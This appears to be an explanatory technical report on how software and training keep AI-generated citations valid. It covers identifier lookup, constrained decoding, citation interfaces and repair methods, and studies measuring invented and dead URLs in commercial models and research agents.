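The simplest method gives each document a short number and keeps the titles and URLs in a separate table. When the model writes [4], the software looks up entry 4 and prints the full reference, so the model never has to copy a URL. If the model writes [7] and the table has no entry 7, the software can delete the citation or ask the model to try again.

Szeider (2026) applies this idea to bibliographies in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. His software, MCP-DBLP, lets a model search DBLP, a database of over six million computer-science publications. When the model finds a paper, it immediately passes the paper's database key to the software, because it might garble a key that it had to recall later. The software then fetches the reference from DBLP and writes it straight to a file.

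Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". These are the average results of three experiments, as percentages:

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the reference | DBLP search, software fetches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
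| Nothing found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Corrupted details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

With web search, the model changed an author's name from "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers. When it searched DBLP, it no longer altered or invented details, even when it wrote the reference itself. Fetching the reference directly also eliminated the omissions. The test favours DBLP because Szeider took both the papers and the correct references from it.

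Szeider attributes the wrong papers to vague descriptions, since the share of wrong papers was similar in all three set-ups. But web search found nothing for 30% of the descriptions, and about 27% of the references it did return were to the wrong paper, compared with 16% when the software fetched references from DBLP. Better search therefore probably also helped the model choose the right paper, although the descriptions for which web search found nothing may have differed in other ways.

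### Restricting the next token

A lookup catches a bad identifier after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it at all. At each step, the software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token t is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a), summed over every a in A

Suppose the model has just opened a citation bracket after "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019". With invented probabilities, the restriction has this effect:

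| Document number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.5625 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0 |

The probability of [7] passes to the other four numbers, including the wrong ones. The chance that the model's first citation is [1] or [3] rises from 15% to almost 19%. The restriction therefore replaces some fabricated citations, which a lookup would have caught, with citations of the wrong document, which a lookup can't catch.

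This matters most when no document supports the statement, because every permitted number is then wrong. The software should also let the model omit the citation or abstain. It could record how much probability the restriction removed, since a model that assigns high probability to a forbidden number may have nothing suitable to cite.

Software can restrict quotations in the same way, by permitting only tokens that continue a passage in the supplied context. This is why GopherCite's quotations were exact. But the restriction applies one token at a time, so the model can start a quotation and end up in the wrong passage. For example, documents [1] and [4] both begin "The city museum in". A model that would otherwise continue with "Tarvenia's capital" can choose only "Port" or "Dorvik". If it gives "Port" the higher probability, the quotation will be exact but about the wrong museum.

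### Interfaces that return exact text

Some developers build the lookup into their products. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits text documents and PDFs into sentences. Claude uses a compact internal format to mark which sentences support each claim. The software then converts these marks into the exact source text and its location (a character range in a text file or a page range in a PDF). Developers can also divide a document into custom blocks, such as one per list entry.

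According to a usage guide from Anthropic, the feature won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. The guide also reports that the feature had higher citation recall and precision than prompting in Anthropic's own tests. The restriction to supplied documents would exclude [7], but Claude could still cite [1], and the interface would correctly return the sentence about Port Halsa. That sentence would at least make the error easier to see than a bare number, because it names the wrong city.

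The guarantee has limits. Claude can't cite images or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text. It receives each document's title but can't cite it, so an answer may include a date that appears only in the title, without a citation. The interface numbers documents from 0 and PDF pages from 1, and a developer who mixes these up will send readers to the wrong place even when Claude cited the right passage.

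### Agents that select from what they found

A research agent has no fixed list of documents, but its software can record the sources it finds and accept only those. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment of this kind built on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The agent receives a passage with one citation removed. It can search titles and abstracts, search inside papers, look for a phrase in a particular paper, or ask for more context. It finishes by selecting a paper from its search results.

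On CiteME, a set of 130 such passages, DeepSeek-R1 matched the author's citation 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. Kimi K2 matched it 59.7% of the time, but 71.6% of its first choices were acceptable when Choi and colleagues also counted alternatives that human annotators had approved.

*ATTRICITE*, from September 2026, uses this environment to train Qwen3 4B with GRPO. For each of 350 passages, the agent makes eight attempts of up to five actions each. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent selects the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. The reward needs no penalty for invented references, because the agent can't select one.

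The test used 299 passages from papers published in 2025, and none of the papers they cite appeared in the training data. The results separate two kinds of failure. An agent may never find the right paper, or it may find it and select another. These are averages over three runs, as percentages, except for the fixed search:

| System | Found the right paper | Selected it once found | Overall accuracy |
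|---|---|---|---|
| Top result of a fixed search | 35.5 | – | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 58.6 | 84.2 | 49.4 |
| *ATTRICITE* | 68.1 | 87.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.9 | 89.8 | 63.7 |

Overall accuracy is the product of the other two columns. Most of the gain came from better searching. For example, given a passage about a model's decision to refuse a harmful request, the untrained agent drifted into searching for cognitive psychology, while the trained agent kept to the passage's wording and found the paper. Training also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages from 42.9% to 54.1%, although all the training passages came from computer science. A larger untrained model, Gemma 4 31B, still did better on the main test, with 72.0%.

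The scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the dataset includes a passage only if a simple search based on its words finds the cited paper among the top 20 results.

The remaining selection errors resemble citing [1] when the correct source is [4]. For example, one passage cites FlashAttention-2, a method for making language models faster. In all three runs, the trained agent found the right paper but selected the original FlashAttention paper instead. Both papers exist, so checking that the identifier is real would not reveal the error.

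The citations originally given in the passages are also an imperfect answer key. Reviewers examined 100 of the recorded citations and judged that 68 directly supported the passage. They found a plausible alternative source for 15.

### Invented URLs and dead ones

Many commercial products search the open web, and they don't necessarily limit their citations to pages they have found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often the resulting URLs fail. A URL that fails today may once have worked, so their April 2026 study separates invented URLs from dead ones in two steps:

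1. A program requests each URL. An error or a failed connection marks it as not working, except for error 403, which usually means that a site blocks automated visitors.
2. The program looks up each failed URL in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the URL is dead but was once real. If not, it counts as invented.

They applied this to answers that ten systems had written to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. The last three columns are percentages of each system's URLs:

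| System | URLs | Invented | Dead but once real | All not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
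| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 18.5 |

All of these systems have since been superseded, so the rates are a record of 2025 products and not of current ones.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent more URLs than models that search once (pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%). But nearly three-quarters of the agents' URLs came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest rates in the table. The evidence therefore better supports a difference between these two products than between the two types of product. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this from outside.

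A search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that cites its search results should occasionally cite one of them. Four OpenAI models never did, which suggests that they were composing URLs from parametric memory. The samples were small, but if even 5% of the links had pointed to such pages, each model would have cited about 15 to 20 of them.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds. That seems too strong, because they would count a real page as invented if it had disappeared and the Wayback Machine had never archived it.

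They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models on 2,177 expert questions and collected 168,021 URLs. The share of URLs that didn't work was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. The URLs came from separate fields where the three companies' interfaces list web sources, which can include pages that a search returned but the answer never cited. The rates may therefore partly reflect out-of-date search indexes.

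### How far self-correction helps

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a checking tool called urlhealth. It labels a URL as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of URLs that didn't work fell sharply:

| Model | Without the tool (%) | Final answers with the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
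| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

This works only if the model acts on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing URLs the tool had flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of URLs still didn't work.

The final rates are also somewhat too low, because the tool labelled 10–20% of URLs unknown, and these don't count as failures. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown URLs from the original answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown URLs in the corrected answers is dead, roughly another 1.4 to 2.2% of all URLs don't work.

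An existence check also doesn't test whether the replacement is relevant. A model whose URL fails the check could swap it for any live page, just as a model could replace [7] with the railway document. A reward that checks only existence has this weakness. DOIs have the same problem, because a working DOI may belong to a different paper.

Asking a judge model to check whether each cited paper supports the claim is not a simple remedy. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the citations that authors had used in CiteME. It accepted only 17% of them when given the cited paper's abstract, and 36% when given the full text. A system that deleted every citation this judge rejected would lose most of the good ones.

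### Repairing citations to supplied documents

When the documents are already in the input, software can search them for a source that better matches a statement. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) audited a commercial system and found that its citations often failed to support its statements. For one of the models they tested, about 80% of the facts that the cited source didn't support appeared in another retrieved document, so the model had used the right information but cited the wrong source.

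*CiteFix* splits an answer at its citations and compares each statement with every retrieved document. If the model gave a statement two citations, *CiteFix* replaces them with the two best-matching documents. The simplest version counts shared words. Another gives this count a weight of 0.8 and the document's relevance to the question a weight of 0.2. A slower version uses a trained model to compare meanings.

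Repairing citations by word matching can remove a correct one. Suppose the model correctly writes "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019 [2][4]". Documents [1] and [4] each share six distinct words with this sentence, while [2] shares only "the" and "capital". The repair would change [2][4] to [1][4], which removes the document that names Dorvik as the capital. If the model had cited only [4], the repair couldn't add [2], because it keeps the number of citations the same.

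Human auditors graded answers to 50 questions and found that repair helped one model but could harm another. For the cheapest of the three proprietary models, word matching with question relevance improved overall accuracy by 15.5%, and the trained version improved it by 15.8%. For another model, which already cited well, word matching with question relevance made the answers worse, while the trained version left accuracy unchanged. Most of the published percentages fit a starting score of 38 correct answers out of 50 for the cheapest model. If that was the score, either method gave the cheapest model about six more correct answers, and word matching gave the other model about four fewer. A developer should therefore test a repair method on the model it will correct.

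Citention, the system that Buchmann and Gurevych built after their CiteControl tests, keeps the model's own citations as evidence instead of overwriting them. It gives every supplied document a score that combines three signals:

- **Generation:** how probable the model's citation of that document was, or zero if the model didn't cite it.
- **Attention:** how much attention the model paid to the document while writing the answer.
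- **Retrieval:** how well the document matches the question and answer, according to a search method.

Citention uses a small statistical model to learn how much weight to give each signal, then cites the documents with the highest scores. The language model itself needs no further training. Citention can't cite an invented identifier, because it scores only the supplied documents.

On multi-step questions, the attention signal helped most with the document that contains the answer, such as [4]. The retrieval signal helped more with documents for earlier steps, such as [2], because it also uses the words of the question. For each of the six models tested, combining all three signals gave citations that were on average at least 5% better than the model's own.

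Attention worked less well for Qwen models than for Llama models, and a model's written reasoning interfered with it unless the software ignored that text. Citention also requires the number of documents to cite, which Buchmann and Gurevych set in advance. In ordinary use nobody knows this number, and a fixed one would give some answers too few sources and others too many.

### What training still has to supply

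Even when a system guarantees valid identifiers, the model still has to do the harder parts of the task: find the right sources, cite all the ones it needs, and recognise when none of them is enough. About one in six of the references that Szeider's software fetched was an accurate record of the wrong paper, and *ATTRICITE* chose the wrong paper in about one in eight cases where it had found the right one.

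Training can also teach a model to repair its own citations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FineRef* that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reflect on its errors and correct them beat GPT-4 by up to 18% in citation F1 on the ALCE benchmark. Models tested on ALCE cite from a short numbered list, so the difficulty is mostly in choosing the right sources from it.

Limiting a model to a list of identifiers also has a drawback, because the model can't cite a good source outside the list. That suits a strict rule to answer only from supplied documents, but a research assistant may be able to name a relevant book that its search missed. Rao and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, limiting agents to URLs they have visited, which would have the same drawback.

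A rigid format can stop a capable model from answering. In the *ATTRICITE* test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32.8%, but 154 of its 299 attempts ended in an error before it selected a paper. When it did select one, it was right about 68% of the time. An output format can also conflict with the citation format. Anthropic warns that Claude may give few or no citations if it is told to answer only in JSON, a format for structured data. Anthropic recommends asking for one cited line per field and converting the lines to JSON afterwards.

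None of these studies compared the same model with and without constrained decoding, so it is less clear how much the method harms answer quality. The effect should be small if the software restricts only the numbers inside citation brackets. Forcing whole sentences to match the documents would do much more harm. No document contains the sentence "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019", so the model could only quote [2] and [4] and leave the reader to connect them.
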